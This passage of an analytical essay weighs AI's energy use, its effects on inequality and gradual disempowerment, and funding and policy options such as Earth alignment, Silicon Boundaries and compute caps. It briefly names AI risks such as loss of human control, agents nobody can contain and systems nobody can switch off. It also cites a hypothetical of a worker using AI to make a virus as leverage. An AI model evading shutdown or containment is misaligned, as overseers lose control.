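AI can worsen overshoot through its own energy use, but it can also change how much energy everyone else uses. The IEA's *AI and climate change* estimates that data centres' electricity use causes about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year, or 0.5% of all emissions from burning fuel. The agency's newer summary, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, projects that this will rise to about 350 million tonnes in 2035.

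AI could also reduce emissions by helping to find methane leaks, run factories more efficiently, choose better routes for lorries and control heating in large buildings. The IEA estimates that existing uses could save 1,400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035 if people adopted them widely. That is four times the data centres' own emissions, and about 5% of energy-related emissions that year according to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025). But the IEA sees "no momentum" that would ensure this adoption, and companies also use AI to find and produce oil and gas.

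A third effect comes through economic growth. If AI makes workers more productive, people will earn more and buy more things that take energy to make or use. Spencer and Singh calculate that energy use would rise by 0.9–2.6% if AI raises world GDP in 2035 by 1.3–3.8%, as one forecast has it. The table gives all three effects in exajoules (EJ), of which the world uses roughly 650 a year.

| Effect in 2035 | Size | Basis for the estimate |
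|---|---|---|
| Electricity for all data centres | 3.4–5.9 EJ used | Server shipments and planned projects |
| Savings from existing uses of AI | Up to about 14 EJ saved | Case studies, extended to whole industries |
| Extra economic growth | 6–19 EJ used | Exploratory economic models |

Spencer and Singh warn against simply adding these three forecasts together, because the data-centre forecast is much more certain than the other two. The ranges leave it unclear whether AI will raise or lower total energy use, but they suggest a change of a few per cent at most by 2035, so AI would not be a main cause of overshoot by then. The IEA expects energy policy and technology to matter far more than any growth AI brings. All this assumes that AI speeds up the economy only modestly.

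### How much of the saving would last

The rebound effect could cancel some or all of the savings. Suppose software lets a self-driving car use 10% less energy per kilometre. If its owner then travels 12% further, perhaps because she has given up the train, the car uses 0.9 × 1.12 = 1.008 times as much energy as before, which more than cancels the saving.

The same reasoning applies to the IEA's estimate for 2035. If a is the share of the potential savings that people achieve and r is the share of those lost to rebound, then in millions of tonnes:

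net saving = 1,400 × a × (1 − r) − 350

With full adoption and no rebound, AI saves 1,050 million tonnes of emissions. With half the adoption and half of that saving lost to rebound, what remains equals the data centres' own emissions, so the net saving is zero. Studies of ordinary improvements such as insulation and more efficient cars have found rebounds from about a tenth of the expected saving to more than half, though the higher figures usually include economy-wide effects. The IEA warns that rebound could wipe out AI's savings but doesn't estimate how large the rebound will be.

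AI data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025, even though energy use per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Many tasks have become much larger. If they had stayed the same, people would have had to run at least 15 times as many to use that much electricity. Spencer and Singh estimate that a medium-sized model's chips use about 0.05 watt-hours to produce a simple text, while an AI agent that reasons through several steps can use about 50 watt-hours.

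Cheaper computing helped make these larger tasks affordable, so part of the increase is rebound. But people would have wanted more capable AI even if efficiency had improved more slowly. Calculating the rebound requires estimating how much they would have used in that case.

### Adding data centres to World3

World3 is one candidate for combining these effects. In *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model*, Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker (2025) of the University of Toronto tested whether the 2004 version could include AI. They first tried to build a separate AI sector, but it needed too much data, so they changed only the part of the model that deals with long-lived pollution.

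Guliyeva and colleagues added data centres as a third source of pollution, alongside industry and farming. They assumed that a share of industrial output goes to AI, and converted this spending into pollution using estimates of AI's carbon emissions and electronic waste. Pollution per unit of spending falls over time as technology improves, but not below a fixed minimum. They ran the business-as-usual scenario from 1900 to 2100 with and without the new source.

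| Year | Extra long-lived pollution with AI | Increase in humanity's ecological footprint |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| 2040 | 3.8% | 8.4% |
| 2060 | 21.7% | 7.1% |
| 2080 | 37.3% | 3.8% |
| 2100 | 45.4% | 10.7% |

The footprint measures the land needed for farming, for buildings and roads, and for absorbing pollution. With AI, pollution peaks later and only 4% higher. In 2100 it is 45% higher than without AI, but this is a percentage of a smaller amount, because pollution is by then falling in both runs. If it had dropped from 100 to 20 without AI, for example, an extra 9 units would be a 45% increase. The slower recovery could still do harm, because pollution in World3 reduces harvests and shortens lives.

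Guliyeva and colleagues added a source of pollution and nothing that would reduce it, so the direction of the result was predictable. They call the work a proof of concept and say that any of their estimates for AI could change tenfold with new evidence. They left out AI's effects on productivity, land and mineral resources, as well as any savings in other industries. This version of the model can therefore show how the effects of extra pollution would spread through the world economy, but not whether AI worsens overshoot on balance.

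The model doesn't answer Harvey's question about shortages either. It sets spending on AI as a fixed share of industrial output, so that spending falls when industry collapses. This limits AI, but the model has no measure of what AI can do, so it can't show whether a dangerous system would arrive before the collapse.

### Explosive growth and waste heat

AI would put far more pressure on the planet if it made the whole economy grow explosively. Spencer and Singh mention a scenario by Korinek and Suh in which growth reaches 18% a year after AGI arrives, and some forecasters discuss 30% or more. If energy use rose in step with output, it would increase 60-fold in about 180 years at 2.3% annual growth, but in only 16 years at 30%.

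At that scale, the waste heat that Pueyo expected from abundant fusion power would noticeably warm the planet. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, or 0.04 watts for each square metre of the Earth's surface, and the heat has almost no effect on the global climate. Sixty times as much would be 2.4 watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps roughly 4 watts per square metre, and the IPCC expects that to cause 2.5–4°C of warming. By this rough comparison, waste heat alone would cause about 1.5–2.5°C.

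Nuclear fission would cause the same problem as fusion. Solar panels mostly avoid it because they collect sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, although dark panels absorb more of it than pale sand does. But typical panels supplying 60 times today's energy would cover an area roughly the size of Africa. Much of that land now supports farms, forests and wildlife, so solving the heat problem this way could worsen the damage to the biosphere.

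Decoupling, which means producing much more with the same energy, could prevent both problems. The last column of the table shows how much energy use per unit of output would have to fall each year to keep total energy use constant.

| Economic growth per year | Time for output to grow 60-fold | Yearly cut in energy per unit of output |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 180 years | 2.2% |
| 10% | 43 years | 9% |
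| 18% | 25 years | 15% |
| 30% | 16 years | 23% |

Since 2000, the world economy has grown by 3.3% a year and energy use by 1.9%, so energy per unit of output has fallen by about 1.4% a year. In rich countries, energy use per person has fallen by 15% since the mid-2000s while GDP per person has risen by a quarter. Critics of decoupling point out that these countries also import goods that take energy to make abroad. If the world economy grew by 30% a year, energy per unit of output would have to fall about 17 times as fast as it has since 2000 to keep energy use level.

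Computing has already managed this: chips that do 30–40% more work per unit of energy each year cut the energy needed for each calculation by 23–29%. But turning ore into metal takes a minimum amount of energy that no software can reduce. If industries like that couldn't expand, almost all growth would have to come from things like software, entertainment and scientific knowledge. An industry that makes up half of output today and stays the same size would be less than 1% of an economy 60 times as large. Such growth is physically possible, but the result would resemble the economy Pueyo warns about, which is rich in virtual goods but still short of food.

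Explosive growth also makes the delays in World3 much more dangerous. If harm takes 20 years to appear, emissions growing at 30% a year would rise 190-fold before anyone saw the first damage. At 7% a year, the rate in Meadows and colleagues' example, they would rise about fourfold.

Present construction times make such growth hard to imagine. An economy growing at 30% a year would expand 4-fold to 14-fold during a five- to ten-year wait for a grid connection. People who expect explosive growth answer that robots would build power stations and factories much faster than people do. If they are right, the AI systems directing those robots would already have to be extremely capable when the boom began, some 15 years before waste heat became a serious problem.

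## How inequality and AI risk act on each other

If robots could build power stations and factories without human help, most of the income would go to whoever owned the robots. Economists divide national income into the labour share, which firms pay for work, and the capital share, which goes to the owners of machines, buildings and software. How the two shares change as machines multiply depends mainly on how easily firms can replace people with machines.

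### The labour share

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 20% more machines per worker, σ is 2. If they use only 5% more, it is 0.5. Early growth models set σ at exactly 1. As *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) explains, this fixes labour's share in advance and rules out technology that benefits owners at workers' expense. A more flexible formula allows for it:

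Y = [a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

labour's share = (1 − a)·L^ρ / [a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ]

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and a is the weight on capital. Suppose a is one third and both K and L start at 1, so labour receives 67% of income. Now suppose K grows a hundredfold while L stays at 1. If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5 and K^ρ is 10. The capital term becomes 10/3 and the labour term stays at 2/3, so labour's share falls to (2/3)/4, or 17%. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and K^ρ is only 1/100, so labour's share rises above 99%.

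| σ | Output | Labour's share | Total wages | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | Over 99% | 2.2 times | 2% of its old level |
| 1 | 4.6 times | 67% | 4.6 times | 4.6 times |
| 2 | 16 times | 17% | 4 times | 40 times |

In the first row, most of the machines are nearly useless because nobody is free to run them, and owners bid up wages to attract workers. In the last row, workers earn four times as much as before but fall far behind the owners. Wages can therefore rise while the labour share falls. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models AI separately from ordinary machinery and finds that more AI lowers wages only if σ between AI and people is above about 3.

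### Piketty's argument and full automation

In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Most economists thought he was wrong about the past. His argument holds only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, is above 1, and most estimates put it below. When owners accumulate more machines, they compete for the same workers, so wages rise and the return on capital falls.

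In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel agree with critics that Piketty was wrong about past inequality, but they expect AI to make his theory true. They argue that owners of capital have had to compete for workers, which raised wages and kept inequality in check. Once machines can do every job, owners no longer need to compete for workers, and nothing corrects the growing concentration of wealth.

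Their estimate uses the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth. But income could become even more unequal than that, because the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in housing, which can't be used to make robots, while the Gini coefficient for share ownership is above 0.9. The highest Gini coefficient for income recorded in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

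After that, small differences in returns compound. If one family earns 10% a year, another earns 8%, and both reinvest everything, the ratio between their fortunes grows about sixfold in a century. Large investors can already buy into fast-growing private companies that are closed to small savers. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steep, progressive and worldwide tax on capital could stop the spiral. The tax has to be worldwide because robot factories can be built anywhere. An investor who redirects all new investment from a high-tax country to a low-tax one needs about a decade to hold twice as much in the low-tax country if the return is 5% a year, but only one year if it is 100%.

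Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds it plausible that labour's share of income will fall but doubts that it will reach zero. For that to happen, capital would have to keep growing faster than labour for ever, unless people became worse than machines at everything. But investors stop adding machines once the return no longer covers the cost of owning them, and rapid progress raises that cost by making last year's machines obsolete. If equipment loses 30% of its value each year and savers want 3% for waiting, every new machine has to return more than 33% a year, however many already exist. Labour's share might therefore settle at 30%.

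He also objects to the tax. If savers insist on a certain after-tax return, they respond to a tax by saving less, so firms have fewer machines for each worker and wages fall. A worldwide tax wouldn't prevent this, because people can avoid it by spending their money instead of investing it.

This objection is strongest during a transition, while most people still live on wages. Someone who earns almost nothing from work has little to lose from lower wages and could gain from payments that the tax funds. Even if Albrecht is right about the long-run outcome, a fall in labour's share of income from about 60% to 30% would shift a very large amount of income and influence to owners.

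*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) supports parts of both positions. In its simulation, taxes on wealth reduced inequality, while taxes on income left it as high as with no policy. Some of the reduction was only apparent, because capital had left the country. Labour's share of income recovered from about 40% to 60% when the economy created enough new kinds of work for people.

### Young workers since 2022

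So far, evidence from actual jobs tells us more about differences between workers than about the division between workers and owners. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It ranks occupations by how much of the work AI could do and tracks employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026.

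Total employment in their sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so they found no sign of mass job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. It comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

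Other causes could produce a similar pattern. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates, since expensive borrowing discourages firms from hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap persisted when they accounted for interest rates and remote work, and when they left out technology firms and computer occupations. The gap has also kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

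Timing is a more serious difficulty. Exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging in some respects around the Covid pandemic. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers found similar effects on young people in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022, so it can't explain a decline that began before then. The gap also shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for education, but this is hard to interpret, because if AI replaces book learning first, controlling for education removes part of AI's own effect.

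Finally, the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and the ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. AI probably explains some of the decline in hiring, but how much is unknown. Even if AI explains all of it, the result is a gap between age groups, and pay hasn't fallen to match. This doesn't yet show that income is moving from labour to capital.

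### Countries that own AI and countries that supply it

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Trammell and Patel attribute this to cheap labour, which becomes much more productive when a country imports equipment and know-how. If machines can do all the work, cheap labour no longer attracts factories, and each country's income depends on how much capital it already has.

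A few countries have most of the relevant capital. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its dataset and China about 15%, though the dataset covers only a fraction of the world's AI chips.

Poorer countries supply much of the material. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines roughly three-quarters of the world's cobalt, which goes into batteries, and is a leading source of tantalum, which goes into electronic components. Nearly three-quarters of its people live on less than $2.15 a day. AI will increase demand for some minerals, but owning them is unlikely to close the gap with richer countries. Natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, so the poorest countries would receive only about that share from owning every mine and oilfield. Foreigners also own many of the resources in poorer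 countries, including about half of South Africa's.

Data workers have little bargaining power either. In January 2023, *Time* magazine reported that Kenyans who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. OpenAI paid their employer, Sama, a contract fee of $12.50 an hour. Sama said the fee also had to cover its other costs.

Governments also lose tax revenue when AI's owners live abroad. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models the public finances of the European Union, where governments tax wages more heavily than capital. When automation shifts income from workers to owners, it reduces tax revenue even if the economy grows. If foreigners own all the new capital, the income they receive can escape both consumption and capital taxes. The model leaves out job losses, which would reduce revenue further.

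The dangers of AI are shared more evenly than the profits. A loss of control over AI could kill people in Kinshasa as easily as in San Francisco, so countries without AI companies have strong reasons to want strict safety rules. But they have little power to impose such rules, because the companies, the chips and the courts with jurisdiction over them are in other countries.

### Weak states and protected elites

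Inequality might also make AI more dangerous by weakening governments. Bales's account of would-be elites who turn against the state resembles one in *End Times* (2023) by Peter Turchin, who studies cycles of political unrest. Turchin argues that when wages lag behind economic growth, wealth flows to the top and more people become rich or educated enough to expect high positions, but the number of positions grows much less. The state meanwhile runs short of money. The number of American households worth at least $10 million rose about tenfold between 1983 and 2019. AI could add to the number of disappointed candidates if it eliminates entry-level jobs for graduates.

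In 2010 Turchin predicted a decade of growing instability in the United States and western Europe. Protests and riots did increase, but one correct forecast this broad is modest evidence for his theory. Inequality and state weakness also cause each other, since a weak state collects less tax from the rich and so allows inequality to grow. And unrest doesn't always end in breakdown. Turchin cites Britain in the age of the Chartists, a mass movement for the vote, when reforms helped the country avoid a revolution. The same uncertainty carries over to Bales's polycrisis model.

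In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson emphasise who chooses technology and who suffers from mistakes. They argue that workers gain from new machines only when they have enough power to demand a share. British workers' real wages, for example, barely rose during the first decades of industrialisation. They also describe how Ferdinand de Lesseps, who had built the Suez Canal, persuaded French investors to back a sea-level canal across Panama. He dismissed engineers' warnings and directed the project mostly from Paris. About 20,000 people died, largely from yellow fever and malaria, and the company went bankrupt.

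Politicians can act quickly once they are no longer protected from a problem, as Parliament did over London's sewers. Between 1831 and 1858, cholera killed tens of thousands of people in Britain, and Parliament put off the expense of a proper sewer system. When the stench from the Thames reached the Houses of Parliament in the hot summer of 1858, members took only weeks to pass a bill to pay for one.

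### Whether this raises the chance of catastrophe

Both mechanisms make it plausible that an unequal society would respond badly to AI's milder harms. Politicians who never apply for entry-level jobs or depend on automated benefit decisions may be slow to notice problems with them, as Parliament was slow to respond to cholera. It is harder to argue that such a society would also respond badly to catastrophic risks, because rich people have as much reason as anyone to prevent extinction if they believe the danger is real.

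Rich people may even have more reason than others to avoid extinction risk from AI. Jones calculates how much of this risk is worth accepting for economic growth, and assumes that extra consumption is worth less to people who already have a lot. When γ, which sets how quickly that value falls, is 2, a year at average consumption is worth 6 and a year of unlimited consumption is worth 7. An average person should therefore accept a risk of up to 1/7, or 14%, in exchange for unlimited consumption. For someone who already consumes a hundred times as much, a year is worth 6.99, so they should accept a risk of at most 0.14%. This holds only if rich people want AI for what they can buy with the profits. If they want power, fame or a much longer life, they may accept far more risk.

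Inequality can also provoke resistance that slows AI down. *Why do we need social singularity* criticises accounts of gradual AI catastrophe for including only feedback that makes matters worse, as though people would lose their jobs and influence without organising. Angry voters might demand strict controls on AI companies. But they might also elect a leader who dismantles regulators or promises to win an AI race. Inequality could therefore raise or lower AI risk, and nobody has estimated by how much.

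Unequal power looks more dangerous than unequal income. The Soviet Union had much smaller income differences than most Western countries, yet its leaders could run a secret biological weapons programme and lie about the deaths it caused, because no court, newspaper or opposition party could stop them. A rich society with large income differences and a free press might have exposed the programme sooner. This suggests that, for AI, independent inspectors and protection for whistleblowers matter more directly than the level of income inequality, though very rich people can buy influence over both.

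### Gradual disempowerment

AI could also concentrate power by slowly reducing human influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment. Institutions that no longer need people's labour would have one less reason to serve them. People could lose influence this way even if every AI system does what its operator asks.

The effects in different parts of society can reinforce one another. Suppose a government collects most of its tax from a few automated companies. It cuts spending on schools because it no longer needs skilled workers, and it follows the companies' advice on regulation because it needs their taxes. People who depend on benefits can't fund parties or newspapers that oppose these policies. Meanwhile, AI produces most of what people read and watch, and some of it persuades them that human control is inefficient. In the past, a culture that left its members unable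 to work or feed themselves tended to disappear. If machines do the work, harmful ideas can spread without this check.

Safety tests on individual models would miss much of this. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that no single system causes such a decline, and that much of the prevention therefore has to come later, through how society adopts AI and provides for people's needs.

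Countries that depend on oil revenue are the closest existing comparison. Some of their governments tax citizens little and so have less need of their consent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extended this "resource curse" to automation and called the result the intelligence curse. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. The governments of those two countries spend heavily on citizens but give them little say, which makes them better evidence for the mild form of disempowerment than for the severe one.

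Norway has more oil per person than most of these countries and remains a democracy. It already had strong courts, parties and unions when it found oil in the North Sea in 1969. This suggests that countries with strong institutions before automation have a better chance of keeping them. But Norway has always needed its citizens to work and to defend it, and no country has yet tested whether democracy lasts without either need.

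### Taxes, votes and who stays in charge

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, questions why people would lose their income along with their wages. Some people will still own capital, and AI can invest it for them. If AI systems earned money of their own, governments could tax more than half of it and give the proceeds to citizens. The more likely danger, according to the notes, is that a few owners and officials keep control while everyone else loses it. The notes put the chance that all humans lose power despite successful alignment at about a tenth of the chance of extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This is a guess, but the argument behind it is sensible. A few dozen people who controlled aligned AI would have the motive and the advice they needed to avoid losing power themselves.

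Defenders of the original account reply that people can legally own something without really controlling it. British tax officials collect revenue in the King's name, but the King can't decide how to spend it. Critics answer that kings didn't lose their power unnoticed, since it took a civil war and an execution to begin the process in England. A stronger reply is that people who live entirely on dividends or state payments have nothing to fall back on if the government stops protecting them, whereas a worker whose savings are stolen can earn more.

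Redistribution also depends on a government that still answers to voters. Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments will no longer need high rewards to encourage people to work. Whether democracy will last is less clear. Soldiers and police have sometimes refused to fire on crowds, but a government with robotic forces wouldn't need their consent. *Position* therefore proposes that governments tax AI use by the token (a small unit of the text that models process) before they lose the incentive to share the proceeds.

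Trammell and Patel suggest that citizens could keep political power even when nobody needs their work, because power can also come from the ability to destroy. For example, a worker might use AI to make a virus, then demand a yearly income for not releasing it. Trammell and Patel don't recommend this, and hope people will find a form of power strong enough to give everyone a say without threatening the world.

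Giving everyone equal access to dangerous AI would increase the risk that someone uses it to cause a catastrophe. Suppose one person in ten million would use an AI system to start a pandemic. If 1,000 people have access, there is about a 1 in 10,000 chance that the group includes such a person. If 100 million have access, it would include about ten. Wider access would also let more people find faults in the system or use it to develop vaccines, but a single successful attack could outweigh years of such benefits.

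Governments can share the money from AI without sharing its most dangerous abilities. They could pay every citizen an equal dividend from a tax on AI companies and still restrict tools for designing pathogens to vetted laboratories. This policy would reduce misuse and income inequality, but it would also give whoever vets the laboratories a great deal of power, making it easier for a small group to abuse its control of AI.

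## What a joint framing changes in funding, research and law

Treating AI risk, ecological damage and inequality as one problem, rather than separately, might change how people spend money. The size of the change depends mostly on when each danger is likely to cause harm and how strongly they interact.

### Where the next grant should go

Suppose a foundation puts the chance of a permanent catastrophe this century at 5% from AI and 1% from ecological collapse. These numbers are only an illustration, since published estimates vary widely. For the same cost, the foundation can pay for a targeted programme, such as alignment research, that cuts the AI risk by a tenth. Or it can campaign for a root-cause reform of the economy that cuts both risks by the same fraction, r. The gains in percentage points are:

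targeted programme = 0.1 × 5 = 0.5

root-cause reform = r × (5 + 1) = 6r

The gains are equal when r is about 8%. The reform can reduce AI risk slightly less than the targeted programme does and still match it, because it also reduces ecological risk. This advantage is small because most of the total risk comes from AI.

Reforming an economy takes a long time. If two-thirds of the AI risk comes before the reform takes effect, the reform can reduce only the remaining 1.67 points and the 1 point of ecological risk. To remove 0.5 points in total, it has to cut both by about 19% (0.5/2.67). If the reform has only a one-in-four chance of passing, the cut has to be about 75% to give the same expected reduction. Alignment research can fail too, but a foundation can fund it without waiting for reformers to win elections in several countries.

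So far the two risks simply add up. Now suppose that they also interact, and that the interaction adds I points of risk:

total risk = 5(1 − x) + 1(1 − y) + I(1 − x)(1 − y)

Here x is the cut in the danger from AI and y is the cut in the ecological danger. Reducing either danger also reduces the interaction between them. The table compares an AI programme that cuts the danger from AI by 10%, an ecological programme that cuts the ecological danger by 25%, and a reform that cuts both by 7%.

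| Extra risk from interaction | Gain from AI programme | Gain from ecological programme | Gain from reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 2 points | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 4 points | 0.90 | 1.25 | 0.96 |

The reform outperforms the AI programme when the interaction adds more than about 2.3 points, nearly half the AI risk. At that point the ecological programme already outperforms both. A strong interaction is therefore a good reason to spend more on ecological repair, but it doesn't imply that the whole economy has to be rebuilt.

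The ranking also depends on what each programme can achieve. A reform that cut both dangers by a tenth would rank above the AI programme at any level of interaction, while an ecological programme that achieved only a tenth would always rank below it. Interaction does little to help a late reform. If two-thirds of the interaction also falls before the reform takes effect, the required cut drops from 19% to about 16%, however large the interaction is.

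This comparison covers only permanent catastrophe, so a reform that gave billions of people cleaner air and more secure lives could be worth having even if it came last in the table.

The ranking depends on an interaction that nobody has measured, so a fairly small grant to measure it could be worth more than any of the three programmes. Some funders have begun to bring the subjects together. A German project on the systemic and existential risks of AI commissioned *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental effects at each stage from making chips to answering questions. The study recommends asking whether a task needs AI's output at all, as well as how efficiently a model can produce it.

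### Earth alignment

Gaffney, Luers and colleagues (2025), in *The Earth alignment principle for artificial intelligence*, want governments, companies and investors to judge AI by its effect on the planet. They define Earth alignment as developing and using AI in ways that promote planetary stability for the benefit of humankind. A strongly aligned system meets three criteria throughout its life:

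- It speeds up the move to sustainable production and consumption, or at least doesn't obstruct it.
- It gives people fair access to AI tools for sustainability and doesn't concentrate power.
- It supports social cohesion, trust and access to reliable information.

The last two criteria depend on the claim that the problems interact. Inequality reduces trust in institutions, and people who don't trust one another find it harder to protect something they share, such as the climate.

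The Stockholm Resilience Centre's summary of the proposal, *Aligning AI development with planetary and societal sustainability*, says governments should label AI systems "high" or "unacceptable" risk if they clearly threaten the Earth's stability. A regulator could then treat software that finds new oil fields as high-risk even if it works perfectly and runs on solar power. Companies would have to report their social effects as well as their emissions. Gaffney and colleagues also question advertising-based business models, because a company that earns money by making people buy more has little reason to want lower consumption.

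The principle has three criteria but no stated way to weigh them against one another. For example, an AI system might cut the steel industry's emissions but give one company control of the market. Its proponents say the principle covers technical alignment, but none of the criteria requires that people be able to predict or stop a system, so a laboratory could meet all three with an AI that its own engineers didn't know how to control.

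This gap is clearer in a later application of the principle. In *What an Earth aligned economy now requires from AI hyperscalers*, Falk and Gaffney (2026) want the companies that run the largest data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, to match new demand with additional clean electricity in the same region, ideally hour by hour. Emissions may rise for a while, but each company should publish when and how they will start to fall. Falk and Gaffney also want companies to prioritise uses of AI that could cut emissions by very large amounts.

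Falk and Gaffney describe this as "not an anti-AI position", and disclose that several companies in the AI business belong to their organisation, the Exponential Roadmap Initiative. Luers works for Microsoft. These ties may help explain why the proposals address how AI should grow rather than whether it should, though they don't make the proposals wrong.

Falk and Gaffney also warn companies not to subtract the emissions that AI saves from the emissions it enables elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) similarly recommends separate accounts for AI's own footprint, the effects of particular uses and the wider consequences for society. It advises analysts to combine these accounts only after stating what would have happened without AI. People who favour a joint framing therefore still need to measure its parts separately.

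### Silicon Boundaries

The most ambitious attempt to put all these concerns into one framework came from researchers in finance. In March 2026 the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group and Theia Finance Labs, a Berlin research organisation, launched Silicon Boundaries, which they modelled on planetary boundaries. Its directors, Thomä and Caldecott, define a Silicon Boundary as a threshold beyond which the contribution of AI and related technologies to social instability outweighs their benefits. The boundaries fall into nine categories.

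| Category | Example of a concern |
|---|---|
| Information and shared reality | AI agents that pose as people |
| Social cohesion | Screens replacing time spent with others |
| Political stability | AI-made propaganda; loss of human control |
| Economic participation | Job losses and wider inequality |
| Physical and mental health | Addictive design |
| Safety and security | Cyberattacks, biological weapons and agents nobody can contain |
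| Financial stability | Too much investment in data centres |
| Rights and dignity | Mass surveillance; AI systems nobody can switch off |
| Environment | Energy, water and electronic waste |

The first report counted more than 30 boundaries within these categories, and the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *Silicon Boundaries* page now counts 45. None has a published threshold yet. The group is working on thresholds in a three-year programme that also covers indicators, causal pathways, scenarios, jobs, tools for investors and public policy.

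Thomä and Caldecott are candid about where the comparison with carbon breaks down:

- Scientists know roughly how much a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet, but they haven't established how compute affects society.
- The harm depends on what people use compute for, who controls it and how governments respond, as well as on the amount.
- Compute may have large benefits, and nobody knows at what level the total costs exceed them.
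- The right limit may differ by purpose. A society might want less compute for personal entertainment and more for hospitals.

At the launch, Thomä added that the thresholds can move. In the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026), he contrasts them with the point at which an ice sheet becomes unstable, which no government can negotiate. Good regulation and education raise the amount of AI a society can safely absorb, while weak institutions lower it.

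Silicon Boundaries differ from planetary boundaries in more than the data available. Scientists can tell whether the world has crossed a planetary boundary without weighing the benefits of the factories responsible. Whether society has crossed a Silicon Boundary depends on how AI's harms compare with its benefits, so two people who agree about every harm could still disagree about the answer. The framework is also hard to test because its thresholds can move. If a country adopts a lot of AI and stays stable, a supporter can say that its institutions had moved the boundary.

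The framework is more useful as a checklist. An investor who had looked only at carbon might now ask whether a company's product spreads disinformation, or whether a backlash could leave its data centres idle. Thomä and Caldecott call the second danger a "Silicon Bubble", by analogy with coal and oil reserves that lose their value if governments limit warming. They estimate that digital services will add less than 0.1°C to global warming, so global environmental harm is a minor part of their case, though local pollution and water use may matter much more.

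For someone worried about extinction, the checklist has the opposite fault from Earth alignment. It includes loss of control as one of dozens of items, with no indication of whether that risk deserves more attention than screen time.

### Why one compute cap can't easily do two jobs

Safety researchers and ecological economists have both proposed limits on compute, but they want to limit different things. A joint campaign might still be tempted to merge their proposals.

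*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of computing. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Any cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, would have to be in a monitored facility. The treaty would still allow people to use today's AI.

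In *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) focus on total energy use. Earlier computing services stopped needing more power once people had as much search or video as they wanted. Reasoning models keep improving with more compute, so they expect companies to put every efficiency gain into more compute. They suggest a cap on the energy available to data centres, "compute budgets" for people and institutions, or taxes high enough to cover the environmental damage.

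The two caps overlap very little. By a rough calculation, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP on H100 chips working at 40% of their top speed takes about one gigawatt-hour of electricity, which the world's data centres use in about a minute. An energy cap that halved their consumption would still leave enough electricity for more than 200,000 such runs a year. The safety cap would ban any run above that size but would not limit the electricity used to run existing models.

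| Design choice | Cap for safety | Cap for energy |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Large training runs and clusters of chips | Total electricity or emissions |
| Where it has to apply | Almost everywhere, since one secret project could be enough | Useful even in one country or river basin |
| Use of existing models | Allowed | Counts towards the total |
| Better algorithms | Weaken the cap | Let people do more within the cap |
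| Trade in allowances | Could concentrate compute in one dangerous project | Cuts energy use where that costs least |

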